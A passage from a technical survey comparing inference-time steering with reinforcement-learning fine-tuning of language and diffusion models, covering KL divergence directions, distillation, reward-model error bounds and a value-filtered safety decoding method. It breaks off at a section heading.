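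At the optimum, r(x) − β log(q(x)/p_base(x)) equals β log Z for every text. In the two-token example, the value for AB is 1.79 − ln 4 = 0.405, and the value for AA is 0 − ln(0.267/0.4), which is also 0.405. If c is set to this value, each sample contributes exactly zero to the gradient, so the gradient estimate has no sampling noise at the optimum.

Training on steered samples uses the opposite divergence. If a steering program draws texts from the tilted distribution and the model learns to predict them token by token, training minimises

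KL(p_tilt ‖ q) = E_tilt[log p_tilt(x)] − E_tilt[log q(x)]

The first term doesn't depend on the model, so this is ordinary maximum-likelihood training. A developer without a steering program can train on base-model samples weighted by exp(r/β). At low temperatures, a few samples carry almost all the weight, just as they do when a network learns h by regression.

Researchers usually call KL(q ‖ p_tilt) the reverse KL and KL(p_tilt ‖ q) the forward KL. Both are zero only when q equals p_tilt, so minimizing either one produces p_tilt if the network can represent it and training reaches the minimum.

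### When the network cannot fit the target

Suppose a network fills two positions independently in one step. The target gives AB and BA a probability of 0.49 each, and AA and BB 0.01 each. Minimising the forward KL matches the target's 50–50 frequencies at each position, so the network writes all four texts equally often. Half its output is then AA or BB, which the target produces only 2% of the time. Minimising the reverse KL concentrates the output on one of the two likely texts. The network writes AB about 95% of the time and BA less than 0.1% of the time, or the other way round.

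The forward KL heavily penalizes the model for missing texts that are common in the target, while the reverse KL penalizes it for writing texts that are rare in the target. A developer who wants a single correct answer may prefer the reverse KL, but one who wants a varied set of candidate proteins may not.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in models trained with automatic checkers to using the reverse KL when the model cannot match its target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that the alternative, the forward KL, is difficult to use in practice because it needs samples from the target. Rejection sampling and sequential Monte Carlo can supply at least approximate samples.

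A separate debate uses the same two names for the penalty that ties the model to the base model. Changing the direction of that penalty changes the target itself. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum when the penalty is β KL(p_base ‖ q):

q(x) = β p_base(x) / (λ − r(x))

where λ is now a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the two-token example with β = 1, AB gets probability 0.54 instead of 0.40. Steering with the usual h-function for the same reward would not match a model trained this way.

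This penalty delays concentration, but *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that concentration still occurs when the penalty is too weak for the gap in rewards. Suppose the base model uses the best solution strategy 20% of the time, and all the others score lower by the same amount. The best strategy then takes 95% of the probability once the gap reaches 4.3β with the usual penalty, or about 16β with the reversed one.

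Experiments have given conflicting results about which penalty works better. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), the usual penalty produced a single style of solution, while the reversed one produced several. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the usual penalty worked better for mathematics on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because the reversed one kept the outputs more random than the task required.

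### Distilling a steered model into weights

Distillation connects steering to fine-tuning by using a steered base model as the teacher and training a student network to make the same choices without the value estimate. This can greatly reduce computation at inference. In the bracket experiment, for example, a student trained on VGB's completions would need about 17 steps per string instead of VGB's 393, although VGB would first have to generate those completions.

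The student also needs suitable states to learn from, and Uehara and colleagues compare three sources. States from the teacher's paths match the target, but the student's mistakes can take it to states it never saw in training. States from the student's paths avoid this problem. For diffusion models, the third source is finished images with noise added, which takes much less compute than generating new paths. Training can also mix these sources.

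*Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to proteins, DNA and small molecules, where many rewards have no gradient. Its method, VIDD, draws a next step s′ from a slowly updated copy of the student, then trains the student to predict that step, weighting the loss by exp((V̂(s′) − V̂(s))/β). The value estimate V̂ is the reward of the predicted clean output, so the student learns the bias of that approximation.

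VIDD periodically replaces the copy with the latest student. If each distillation stage were exact, two stages would halve the temperature, just as steering a fine-tuned model towards the same reward does, and three would divide it by three. The final model therefore doesn't match the original base model steered at β.

VIDD obtained higher rewards than DDPO when designing proteins to bind each of two targets. AlphaFold's confidence in the binding was 0.82 for VIDD and 0.79 for DDPO on the first target, and 0.51 and 0.24 on the second. Su and colleagues expected training based on the forward KL to avoid the collapse in diversity seen with policy gradients. But VIDD's diversity fell from about 0.90 to 0.55 on the first target and 0.52 on the second, compared with 0.53 and 0.72 for DDPO. Repeated tilting may explain part of this loss, since it narrows the target distribution no matter how accurately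 the student copies it.

Distillation averages out the teacher's random errors but keeps its systematic ones. When a steering program makes one rollout after each possible first token, its probability of picking A varies with the rollouts. A student trained on many of these choices learns the average, so its probability no longer varies from run to run, but it is still 0.571 instead of the exact 0.667. Training on many independent particle runs likewise dilutes the duplication within each run but keeps any bias from using too few particles. A systematic error in ĥ also passes to the student unless the teacher corrects it with the true final rewards. The student then adds its own fitting errors, which accumulate over long outputs.

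*Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) distilled a search procedure into a robot's policy in two rounds and tested the effects of the student policy and the value estimate separately. Without guidance, the student's success rate rose from 13.3% to 20.0% and then 46.7%. Adding value guidance raised success at every stage. Replacing the first value function with the second, while keeping the first-round policy fixed, raised success from 40.0% to 66.7%. A second tilt can raise success even if the student copied its teacher perfectly, so the gain from guidance doesn't prove that distillation was incomplete.

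### Where training stops short of the optimum

A fine-tuning run usually ends when the budget runs out or the test scores look good, which may be long before J reaches its maximum. Tan and Hong give a formula for what an unfinished run produces in an idealised case. They assume natural gradient flow, in which training moves the output probabilities continuously and no network limits them. Starting from the base model, the distribution after training time t is

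q_t(x) ∝ p_base(x) exp( r(x) (1 − e^{−βt})/β )

This is a tilted distribution with a higher temperature, β/(1 − e^{−βt}). In the two-token example with β = 1, the probability of AB is 0.26 at t = 1 and 0.38 at t = 3, and it approaches 0.40 as t increases.

With a weak penalty, the gap is much larger. At β = 0.1, the optimum writes AB almost always, but at t = 1 the effective temperature is still 1.05 and AB has probability 0.38, compared with 0.40 under no penalty. In a short run, the strength of the tilt therefore depends far more on the length of training than on the stated β. A developer who steers the base model at the β in the training configuration could get a far stronger tilt than the fine-tuned model has. Real optimisers don't follow this flow exactly, so the formula cannot convert a number of updates into a temperature.

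Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods after only 20 updates of an image generator called Z-Image-Turbo. Their method had the best average on five preference and quality scores, but another quality score fell for every trained model. Such a short comparison shows which method improves fastest, and the ranking could change by the time the methods converge.

Clipping can also stop the model from learning at particular denoising steps. PPO and related methods clip to prevent unstable jumps, ignoring a sample's reward signal once an update has moved the model too far from the version that generated the sample. Lee and colleagues found that TempFlow-GRPO clipped heavily at the late, low-noise steps, so much of the computation there had no effect. They made the clipping rule comparable across noise levels and moved rollouts to the steps where more were needed. One late step remained so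 noisy that they stopped training on it.

Without a KL penalty, when several answers earn the top reward, any mixture of them is optimal. Under natural gradient flow, the correct answers would keep their relative odds from the base model. Ordinary gradient steps on the logits change those odds because they raise each correct answer's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most common answers gain most. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling during training without the penalty. With the penalty, the model kept some of the base model's diversity but had lower training accuracy. The penalty helped when the base model was already capable, but it made valid next steps harder to learn when the base model gave them very little probability.

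## Measured comparisons of steering and fine-tuning

Steering and fine-tuning should produce the same distribution if both reach the optimum. A measured gap therefore comes from an error in one of them or from testing them under different conditions. Published experiments usually compare scores, such as average reward or the share of problems solved. None of the experiments below tests whether the steered and fine-tuned models give each output the same probability.

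### What a fair test needs

A comparison should use the same base model, reward and temperature β for both methods. The stated β doesn't reliably indicate how strong the tilt is, because training often stops early and value estimates are inexact, so researchers often plot average reward against KL divergence from the base model. The tilted distribution has the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence, so varying β traces a curve that no method can exceed. If one method has a higher average reward than the other at the same KL divergence, the lower one must be below this curve.

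If steering and fine-tuning reach the same point on the curve, their distributions are equal, because only the tilted distribution reaches that point. But nobody knows where the curve lies for a real language model, and two methods can reach the same point below it with quite different outputs.

A score without a KL divergence is even weaker evidence. In the two-token example, the tilted distribution gives AB a probability of 40%. A model that produces AB 40% of the time and BB the other 60% has the same average reward, 0.717, but it never produces AA or BA, and its KL divergence is 1.08 instead of 0.311. A fair test therefore also needs a measure of diversity.

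A comparison also has to count the computation used both in training and in generating outputs, since fine-tuning takes a large amount once and steering adds some to every output. If training takes as much computation as a million ordinary answers, and steering multiplies the computation for each answer by seven, fine-tuning uses less in total after about 167,000 answers.

If a steering method changes next-token probabilities, one can test directly whether the steered model equals the fine-tuned one. Drawing texts from the steered model, computing each text's probability under both models, and averaging the logarithm of the ratio gives an estimate of the KL divergence between them. Another check needs only one of the two models. At the optimum, r(x) − β log(q(x)/p_base(x)) is the same for every response to a prompt. In the model that writes only AB and BB, it is 0.405 for AB and −0.875 for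 BB, so that model fails the check. A model can pass and still differ from the optimum, because samples don't include good texts that the model never writes.

The table lists five comparisons on language models. The newest method to appear here, ETS, comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*.

| Steering method | Fine-tuned rivals | Same reward? | Reward plotted against KL? | Computation compared |
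|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value augmented sampling | PPO, DPO | PPO only | Yes | Inference |
| Controlled Decoding | PPO, DPO, IPO | Yes | Yes | Inference, in some tests |
| Evolutionary Guided Decoding | DPO, IPO | Yes | Yes | Training |
| ETS | GRPO, VRPO | No | No | Inference |
| Sparse Junction Steering | Released instruct models | No | No | Inference |

None of the five includes a diversity measure in its main comparison. Most of the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results provide little evidence about the largest current systems.

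### Early tests against PPO and DPO

In 2024, Han and colleagues tested value augmented sampling on LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters. They used three rewards for summaries: faithfulness to the source, coverage of the main ideas, and conciseness. Steering earned more reward than PPO at equal KL on the first two. PPO earned more on conciseness, but GPT-4 preferred the steered summaries in 56% of direct comparisons, which suggests that PPO had exploited the reward model. Across all three rewards, GPT-4 preferred steering to PPO 60% of the time. Steering won 49% of comparisons against the best of 128 base-model outputs.

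Value augmented sampling falls short of the optimum even with a perfect value network, so if it beats PPO at equal KL, PPO must fall short too. Han and colleagues' experience supports this explanation. On a dialogue task, their PPO training remained unstable after they tried three codebases and searched over more than 20 settings.

Steering also beat DPO on the dialogue task, winning 55% of direct comparisons. But DPO learned from the dataset's own preference pairs, while steering used a separate reward model, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of steering.

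Han and colleagues also measured the effect of value error. When they increased the value network's training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the network's mean squared error fell from 0.852 to 0.676, and the steered model's reward rose from 0.287 to 0.411.

Mudgal and colleagues compared Controlled Decoding with PPO and with versions of DPO and IPO (a variant of DPO with extra regularisation) trained on pairs scored by the same reward. The base model was PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. One experiment used the logarithm of response length as the reward, which avoids the noise in a learned reward model. Token-by-token steering gave a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than all three fine-tuning methods. They measured KL over whole responses, which is what PPO's objective penalises, so this measure didn't favour steering.

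When the goal was helpful and harmless dialogue, however, token-by-token steering offered little improvement over the fine-tuned models. Value error is a likely cause, because the prefix scorers picked the response people preferred in only 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model. Mudgal and colleagues suspect noisy training data.

A blockwise version did much better. It draws K continuations of M tokens, keeps the one with the highest estimated value, and repeats. Its exact KL divergence is hard to compute, so Mudgal and colleagues use an upper bound of log K − (K − 1)/K per block. The bound is 2.93 for one choice among 50 complete responses and 2.88 for a response of three blocks with six candidates each. The true divergence may be lower, so the plots may understate how well blockwise steering performs. The method's lead at equal KL shows that the fine-tuned models had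 room to improve, even though always keeping the best candidate does not sample from the tilted distribution.

Some of this advantage could come from the extra candidates, so Mudgal and colleagues gave the DPO model the same number of samples (4, 8 or 16) and kept its best response. Blockwise steering still gave the better trade-off for length. For helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise steering of a DPO model performed about as well as choosing the best of four complete responses from that model.

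### Steering with a value network trained in rounds

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 with newer models. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a 1-billion-parameter value network, and fine-tuned the same base model with DPO and IPO. All the methods used the same reward model. They tested each method on 300 dialogue prompts with five random seeds.

At a KL divergence of 0.3, the steered model had an average reward of 1.75, while DPO levelled off at 1.65. IPO's reward fell as its KL divergence grew. These divergences are token-level, but Mudgal and colleagues measured divergence over whole responses, so the two papers' curves are not comparable.

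With GPT-4 as the judge, the steered model beat the base model 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for DPO and 66.6% for IPO. With 300 prompts, the choice of prompts alone can give each win rate a standard error of up to about 2.5 percentage points, and repeating the run with new seeds doesn't remove that error. The paper also doesn't report KL divergence alongside the win rates, which matters because the same approach reached a reward of 3.1 with a beam search that ignores KL.

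The training data also differed. DPO learned from pairs of base-model responses, while the value network's second round of training used text from the steered model. Without that round, the beam-search reward was 2.8, close to the 2.7 of two older value methods. Better data therefore explain much of the gain over those methods, and possibly some of the lead over DPO.

Liu and colleagues estimate that training their value network took half as much computation per batch as training with DPO or IPO. This estimate excludes the computation needed to run the value network every time the model writes a reply.

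### A majority vote against GRPO

ETS (energy-guided test-time scaling) estimates the h-function from fresh rollouts. In the main runs on Qwen3-8B, it draws 10 to 20 candidates for the next 64 or 128 tokens and generates three completions of each. It then picks a candidate with probability proportional to the estimate. With β = 0.1, a completion with reward 1 has a weight of e^10, or about 22,000.

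Li and colleagues assume that no answer key is available during generation. A completion therefore gets a reward of 1 if its final answer agrees with the majority of completions, and 0 otherwise. They trained the fine-tuned rival with GRPO on the MATH dataset for 205 steps. It answers each question once, always taking the most likely next token. The tests cover competition mathematics (MATH500), school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (GPQA) and programming (HumanEval):

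| Method (Qwen3-8B) | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA | HumanEval | Average | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.0% | 89.4% | 34.3% | 58.5% | 60.6% | 1 |
| Best-of-N | 65.2% | 94.1% | 38.9% | 67.1% | 66.3% | 5.2 |
| ETS | 72.4% | 94.2% | 38.4% | 71.3% | 69.3% | 7.4 |
| GRPO | 69.2% | 91.0% | 37.9% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 1 |

ETS has the highest average, but part of its advantage comes from voting. Best-of-N, which generates 30 to 50 answers without steering and picks one by the same majority rule as ETS, matches GRPO's average. Voting could also be applied to the GRPO model, but this test used only one answer from it. Li and colleagues also chose settings such as the number of candidates separately for each benchmark and reported the best accuracy within a time limit, which favours methods with more settings to adjust.

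ETS's lead over GRPO on MATH500 disappears when the answers can be longer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens instead of 512, ETS scores 76.8% and GRPO 77.0%. On AIME24, a harder mathematics competition, ETS scores 18.5% and GRPO 21.6%. A faster version of ETS uses a smaller model to finish the candidates and corrects for the difference between the models. It scores 22.4% on AIME24's 30 problems, ahead of GRPO by about a quarter of one problem.

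The rewards differ, so these scores don't test whether steering and fine-tuning reach the same optimum. If the reward were true correctness and β were 0.1, the exact tilted distribution would give a correct answer 96% of the time on a problem the base model solves once in a thousand attempts. Replacing the majority-vote reward with the true answers raised ETS's accuracy on GSM8K from 94.2% to 97.6%, so the majority vote lowers accuracy even on easy problems.

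Li and colleagues also prove that, with I blocks, M candidates per block and K completions per candidate, the total variation distance from the tilted distribution is at most about I/√M + I/√K, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The constants grow exponentially as β falls. The bound rests on a result that assumes ĥ is within ε of h and includes a term Iε, so it is informative only if ε is below 1/I. With three completions and β = 0.1, ĥ can only be 1 or about 7,300, 14,700 or 22,000. Its errors are therefore often in the thousands, and the bound gives no useful limit for the reported runs.

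The proof also has a gap because it assumes that the average of h over possible next blocks is Z at every stage. By the averaging equation, this average is the h-value of the text so far, which generally equals Z only at the start. The stated constant is therefore unreliable for later blocks.

### Steering only the uncertain tokens

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* applies a value estimate only where the base model is undecided about the next token, as measured by entropy. It compares steered base models with the instruct versions that the developers released after their own fine-tuning. GPT-4o rated responses from 1 to 10 on 100 general requests from AlpacaEval and 100 harmful requests from HEx-PHI:

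| Model and test | Base | Every token steered | Uncertain tokens steered | Released instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |

For Qwen3, the steered and instruct models scored nearly the same on general requests, but they had different training goals. The developers trained the instruct models with different data and rewards, and nobody matched the KL divergence. The result may still help a company decide whether to fine-tune, but it doesn't confirm that the distributions agree.

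Of the two steered versions, the one that left confident tokens alone got higher ratings on general requests. With an exact h-function, steering every token is optimal for the reward it represents, so either the value estimates were noisy at the confident tokens or GPT-4o's ratings favored qualities that the training reward did not.

The paper attributes Llama's shortfall to its base model, which often repeats itself. Llama's rate of repeated three-word sequences was 17% to 21%, compared with 3% to 7% for the Qwen3 models. Unlike the developers' fine-tuning, steering was also limited to the ten most likely tokens at each step, so it could not choose a good token that the base model ranked eleventh or lower.

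Steering every token takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary generation when the value model is as large as the generator. Steering about 20% of the tokens reduces this to roughly twice as much.

### Sampling from a sharpened base model

In a separate group of experiments, the program uses no outside reward and samples from the power distribution, which is proportional to p_base(x)^α with α greater than 1. This is the tilted distribution whose reward is the base model's log-probability, with β = 1/(α − 1). For α = 4, β is 1/3.

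Karan and Du (*Reasoning with Sampling*, 2025) approximate this distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and accepts or rejects the change. They report that a single answer from this procedure is about as accurate as one from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes more accurate. If so, the base model's most likely answers may already contain much of what reinforcement learning seems to add.

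Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, though, while sharpening rewards likely ones. If the base model writes a wrong solution with probability 0.3 and a correct one with probability 0.1, sharpening with α = 4 raises the odds in favour of the wrong solution from 3:1 to 81:1. Sharpening can match reinforcement learning only on problems where the likely solutions tend to be correct.

Later results fit this explanation. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Karan and Du's method with α = 4 and averaged the results over eight seeds. On MATH-500, the method improved accuracy over ordinary sampling by 2.35 to 3.50 percentage points on three base models. On AIME, the gains were inconsistent. For Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2025 competition, the method scored 13.75% and ordinary sampling 9.58%, but always choosing the most likely token scored 13.33%. Models trained with reinforcement learning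 scored about 5 to 14 points higher than the method on four model-benchmark pairs.

In Li and colleagues' rerun on Qwen3-8B, sharpening scored higher than their GRPO model on MATH500 (70.8% to 69.2%) but lower on GPQA (28.8% to 37.9%). Sharpening took about 42 times as long as ordinary generation, even though they had cut the maximum answer length from 3,072 tokens to 512.

A poor score could come from the sampler or the target. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) separates the two by fine-tuning a model towards the power distribution. This experiment is the closest one here to a controlled test of the equality, because steering and fine-tuning share a target. The fine-tuned model approximated the power distribution far better than earlier methods, but it was more accurate than low-temperature sampling only when the base model was already reasonably suited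 to the task. So on other tasks the problem is the target, and a better sampler would not help.

The paper also reports pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, as a check on diversity. Modest fine-tuning raised pass@k, even though sharpening concentrates probability on fewer texts. Fine-tuning may therefore have made useful solutions easier to find without removing too many alternatives.

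Other researchers have worked on making sharpening faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the Markov chain with an approximation that generates one token at a time. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses weighted particles. It matched or beat the MCMC version in 13 of 16 tests, at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on uncertain tokens. Its method had the best or joint-best accuracy in five of nine settings and ran up to 12.6 times faster than the original.

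Exact samplers for the same power distribution would have the same expected accuracy. Any difference between these methods beyond chance must therefore come from errors in approximating that distribution or from different settings. The more accurate method isn't necessarily the better sampler, because a biased sampler can happen to favour correct answers.

### Diffusion models

Li and colleagues also tested ETS on LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter text diffusion model. ETS raised its average on the same four benchmarks from 46.7% to 51.0% but took about 31 times as long as the base model. The fine-tuned model in the comparison, a released version of LLaDA trained on preferences with a method called VRPO, averaged 46.4%, slightly below the base model. Its training did not use the majority-vote reward, so its low score is not evidence that fine-tuning failed to reach the optimum for that reward.

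The image experiments in earlier sections don't provide a matched comparison either. The tests of steepest guidance and Adjoint Matching both used ImageReward as the reward, but with different generators, prompts and tilting strengths, so their scores don't show whether steering or fine-tuning works better.

If the steered and fine-tuned image samplers use the same noise schedule and starting distribution, they can be compared directly by running the steered sampler and recording the difference between the two models' controls at each step. The formula for errors in the drift then gives the KL divergence between the two path distributions. A value near zero would show that the two models produce nearly the same distribution of images. The image results above include rewards, quality scores and diversity, but not this divergence.

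## What each approach guarantees

Steering and ideal fine-tuning both reach the tilted distribution for whatever reward the developer supplies, so even an exact value function leads to the wrong target if the reward is wrong. If a reward model in the two-token example wrongly gives BB the same score as AB, ln 6, then with β = 1 both methods produce BB 55% of the time and AB 22%. The average true reward is 0.39, instead of 0.72 with the correct reward, and neither a better value estimate nor a longer training run can recover the difference.

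### How much a wrong reward can cost

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put a limit on this loss. Let r* be the true reward and r̂ the reward model's score. The squared error of the reward model, averaged over the base model's outputs, is

ε² = E_base[ (r̂(x) − r*(x))² ]

Let q be a distribution the developer would like to match, for example one that contains only correct answers. Its coverage coefficient is

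C = E_q[ q(x) / p_base(x) ]

A large C means that q favours outputs the base model rarely produces, so coverage is poor. If q is the base distribution conditioned on a correct answer, and the base model answers correctly with probability p, then C = 1/p.

The two quantities combine through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

E_q[ |r̂(x) − r*(x)| ] ≤ √(C ε²)

With p = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.5. An error this large is possible, because a reward model that is off by 0.5 on the 1% of answers that are correct and makes no error on the rest has an average squared error of 0.0025, which is ε².

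Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this loss in general. For any algorithm and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case in which the algorithm's average true reward falls short of q's by at least ¼√(C ε²). In the example above, this bound is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem describes the worst case, and a particular reward model's errors may do little harm. It holds however much computation the algorithm uses, so it also applies to fine-tuning that learns only from the same base model and reward model. It would not apply if the algorithm could also use new labels from people or a reliable checker.

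### Why drawing more answers can hurt

Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N base-model answers, can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose the base model answers correctly 20% of the time and the reward model scores those answers 0.9. One wrong answer has probability 0.001 but scores 1, and all other wrong answers score 0.

| Answers drawn (N) | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
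|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 30 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% |

The reward model's score for the chosen answer keeps rising with N, even as accuracy collapses. Up to constants, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall in true reward by

R_max C log(R_max/ε) / N + √N ε

where R_max is the highest possible reward. The first term falls as N grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second rises, because so is an answer that the reward model overrates.

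Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N leaves an error that shrinks only as ε^(2/3), and a matching lower bound shows that it cannot do better in general. At ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times ε. Best-of-N reaches the better rate when q(x)/p_base(x) stays below a modest limit for every output x and N is chosen well.

### A more cautious target

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, ½ E_base[(q(x)/p_base(x) − 1)²], which grows much faster when q raises the probability of a rare output. The optimum is

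q(x) = p_base(x) max(0, (r̂(x) − λ)/β)

where β is now the weight on the χ² penalty and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight grows in proportion to the score, while in the tilted distribution it grows exponentially. The sampler works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and choose λ so that their average weight is 1.
2. Take base-model answers one at a time, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (R_max − λ)/β.
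3. If none of N answers passes, return one more base-model answer.

In the example with the flawed answer, the χ² target is correct 99.4% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98.5% at β = 0.01. The tilted distribution is correct 98.6% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 0.9% at β = 0.01. The two penalties use different scales, so the same β does not give equally strong penalties. The χ² target also fails when β is small enough, and at β = 0.0001 it produces only the flawed answer.

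With β set to about ε/√C, the sampler's shortfall is at most a constant times √(C ε²), which matches the lower bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the sampler needs on the order of √C R_max/ε answers, or about 200 in the case with C = 100 and ε = 0.05. For a fixed β, the guarantee still holds if the sampler draws more answers than it needs, but accuracy can fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level. Developers seldom know C or ε, so in practice they have to tune β.

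Steering and fine-tuning share the tilted distribution as their target, so a limit on that distribution applies to both. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that in some cases the tilted distribution misses the √(C ε²) rate for every choice of β. The χ² target also needs fewer draws for rejection sampling at low temperatures, because the number grows only like R_max/β instead of exponentially.

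The earlier proof comes with a fine-tuning method, χPO, that uses the χ² penalty during training and achieves the same rate. Steering and fine-tuning can therefore also share the cautious target. For steering one token at a time, h(s) becomes the new weight averaged over the base model's completions, and the intermediate values cancel as before.

The measured benefit depends on the reward model. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Best-of-N used 8,192 answers, and the cautious sampler used the β that worked best.

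| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-N | Cautious sampler |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The clear gain is with the weakest reward model, and many of the differences across the paper's tasks are not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong tasks favour best-of-N, because q(x)/p_base(x) can then be the same for every correct answer.

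### How many calls steering needs

Steering with an exact h-function samples from the target distribution in a single pass. If the values are only approximate, VGB still reaches that distribution by backtracking, provided the final weights are exact and it makes enough moves. Both results assume that useful values are available for unfinished texts. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens without them.

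Producing any one text that meets a condition and that the base model could have written is an easier task than sampling from a target distribution. The program can use a process verifier to check whether an unfinished text still has a valid completion.

Without a process verifier, generating text that meets even a simple condition can take an impractical number of queries. Suppose the base model writes D binary digits and a valid text must contain an even number of 1s. The first D − 1 digits are random, and the last digit always makes the number of 1s odd, except after one secret prefix, where it makes the number even. Querying the model on any other prefix only rules out that prefix, so a program has to try about half of the 2^(D−1) prefixes on average, which is more than 500 trillion for D = 51.

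A second theorem covers models with no secrets. In its construction, each digit of a text specifies whether to include one weight from a list, and the text is valid if the included weights add up to a given total. Checking whether a text is valid is easy, but finding a valid one is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

A process verifier can remove the exponential search. Suppose the base model writes D random binary digits and only the all-zero text is valid. Drawing whole texts until one passes takes 2^D × D calls to the model on average, while checking each digit as it is written and redrawing it if it fails takes 2D. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

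The verifier may only move the difficulty elsewhere, though. A perfect verifier for the knapsack task would have to solve an NP-hard problem, and so would a program that computed the exact h-function. Fine-tuning doesn't avoid this difficulty either, because the same lower bounds would apply to a training run that found valid texts from the same information.

A perfect verifier doesn't give exact sampling either. Like grammar masking, it shows only whether a valid ending exists, not how probable one is. Botta and colleagues give the example of random binary strings in which at least one digit must be 0. With three digits, token-by-token checking produces 110 with probability 1/4 instead of 1/7.

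### A safety filter with a value threshold

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines V(s) as the probability that the base model's completion of s will be safe. Value-filtered decoding removes every next token a for which V(sa) is below a threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

The paper proves that, with the exact V, the filtered model is at least as safe as the base model on every prompt, and each prefix it reaches has at least probability c of a safe ending. Removing the lowest-value tokens cannot lower the average value.

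For a finished text, V is 1 if the text is safe and 0 if it is not, so an exact filter with any positive c removes every unsafe ending. If the first token passes, the filter always leaves at least one next token until the text ends, because V(s) is the average of V(sa) over next tokens a, and so at least one of them is at least as safe as the current prefix.

The filter doesn't sample from the base distribution conditioned on safety. In the two-token example, suppose a text is safe if its second token is B, so that V(A) = 0.2 and V(B) = 0.5. With c = 0.3, the filter always produces BB. With c = 0.1, it produces AB and BB with equal probability, as masking does.

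The filter's purpose is to leave most safe responses alone. If the base model is safe with probability p on a prompt, the share of its safe responses that an exact filter would interrupt is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

When the value first drops below c, fewer than a fraction c of the possible endings are safe. So for each unsafe response that triggers the filter, at most c/(1 − c) safe ones do. Since a fraction 1 − p of all responses are unsafe, safe responses that trigger the filter make up at most (1 − p)c/(1 − c) of all responses. Dividing this by p bounds the share of safe responses that trigger the filter. With p = 0.9, the bound is 11% at c = 0.5 and 2.8% at c = 0.2.

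All of these theorems need the exact V. When V is only estimated, Einbinder and colleagues use calibration to restore the limit on needless interventions. They take safe base-model responses that were not used in training and record the lowest estimated value along each one. To keep needless interventions to 5% with 999 such responses, they set the threshold so that at most 49 of these lowest values fall below it. The guarantee then holds for any estimator, as long as the calibration responses and new safe responses come from the same population.

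Satisfying the limit doesn't guarantee safety. A value network that returned random numbers would also satisfy it and make the model no safer. An unsafe response gets through whenever its estimated value stays above c to the end. The practical program can also use a token that fails the threshold, because it draws a limited number of candidates and, if all of them fail, uses the one with the highest estimated value.

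In tests on three datasets, the measured rate of needless interventions closely followed the chosen limit. One set of tests also compared safety with Controlled Decoding:

| Dataset | Base model safe | Controlled Decoding safe | Value filter safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

The settings make these gains less impressive. The limits on needless interventions were 45%, 85% and 65%, and Controlled Decoding ran at the weakest strength the paper tested. The same 8-billion-parameter Llama model both supplied the safety labels for training and judged the results, so the scores measure agreement with that model. Even by its judgment, 6.5% to 7.5% of filtered responses were unsafe, while an exact filter would have allowed none.

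Thresholds can be more robust than exponential weights because an estimation error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the estimates to test this. With noise twice as large as the estimates' usual spread, the filter's safety scores were 94.5%, 87.5% and 89.5%. In theory, thresholds can also be less robust, because a small error can change the filter's choices a great deal if many tokens have values close to the threshold c.

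### Constraints on a robot's path

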